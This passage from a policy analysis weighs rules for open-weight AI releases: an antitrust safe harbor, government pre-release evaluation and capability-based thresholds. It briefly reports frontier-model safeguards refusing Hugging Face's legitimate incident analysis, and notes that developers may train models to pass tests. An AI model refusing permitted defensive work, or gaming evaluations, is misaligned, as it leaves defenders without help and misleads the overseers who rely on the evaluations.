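Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* also makes publication depend on risk tests, but it aims to get American companies to publish more. It proposes a safe harbor from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that AI companies could work together on security and on preventing theft and distillation. In return, companies that accepted the protection would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

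The companies have a reason to accept. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers directly contact their counterparts at rival companies about security. The Manhattan Institute argues that the public would benefit too, because developers can't plan around occasional American releases and increasingly build on Chinese models. It says Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of model downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

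American companies would find it difficult to time their releases. The Manhattan Institute wants models strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and not so valuable that releasing them threatens the companies' intellectual property. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the best open Chinese models were only 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. If an American company waited a year, it might publish a model nobody wanted, but publishing immediately would give away its best product. The Manhattan Institute accepts that there may be little time between too early and too late.

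The agreement would also need a precise definition of "open-weight". Part of the expected benefit comes from many hosts competing to offer each model, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A company could meet a simple definition by publishing weights under a licence like Mistral Large 4's, which requires hosts to get separate permission, and still prevent much of that competition. The agreement should therefore specify hosting rights as well as public weights. It should also set out what happens after a failed evaluation. If failure cancelled the duty to publish, a company that didn't want to release a model would have little reason to fix it.

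#### Who does the testing

Any rule that depends on capability needs a competent evaluator to work well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about another proposal, which would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff or poor tools, the requirement would delay companies without stopping a dangerous model.

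The institute also counts only about five frontier developers, so a well-funded government evaluator might keep up. The rule could help by treating delays differently for each deployment mode. If CAISI missed its deadline, Alder could offer the model through a monitored API, since it could still withdraw access, but it would have to wait before publishing the weights. The rule would need a maximum delay, or an underfunded agency could block open releases indefinitely without ever finding a risk.

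Waiting for access to capable models makes it harder for people to defend computer systems. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, safeguards on frontier models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the intrusion, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own servers. A tiered system should therefore give vetted defenders fast access to capable models, including during an emergency.

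### Choosing a rule for each duty

The table compares the three designs on the qualities that matter most to developers and regulators.

| Quality | Deployment mode alone | Control | Mode combined with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty before release | High if the rule lists exact conditions | Low if a court decides after the harm | Moderate; higher once tests and thresholds are public |
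| Ease of enforcement | Easy to check downloads, harder to interpret licences | Requires evidence about contracts and technical powers | Requires skilled evaluators and access to the model |
| Fit with the risk | Poor, because weak and dangerous models can share a mode | Good for preventable harm after delivery, poor for the release decision unless the rule covers it | Good, if the tests measure the relevant danger |
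| Resistance to relabelling | Weak if developers choose the label, better if regulators check the files | Good against new product names, weaker against contracts that give away authority | Good against new names, but developers may train models to do well on the tests |

Certainty matters most for routine duties that affect many small developers. Someone publishing a modest model shouldn't have to hire a lawyer to predict how a court would interpret "material control", or get a government laboratory's approval for the release. A published checklist of files and licence terms costs less and is accurate enough to decide who is exempt from documentation duties.

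Control is a better basis than category for duties that apply after delivery, such as correcting a fault, keeping records or withdrawing a model. The rule should name the specific power that creates each duty, because a host may be able to withdraw an adapted model without being able to see how a customer uses it. California's broad definition of "deploy" can still determine when a developer must publish a report, but the report doesn't show who could have prevented a later harm.

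Extra testing is worthwhile when deciding whether to publish a very capable model. If the tests find no serious danger, the rule should let Alder publish Heron's weights, even though Alder will then lose control of them.
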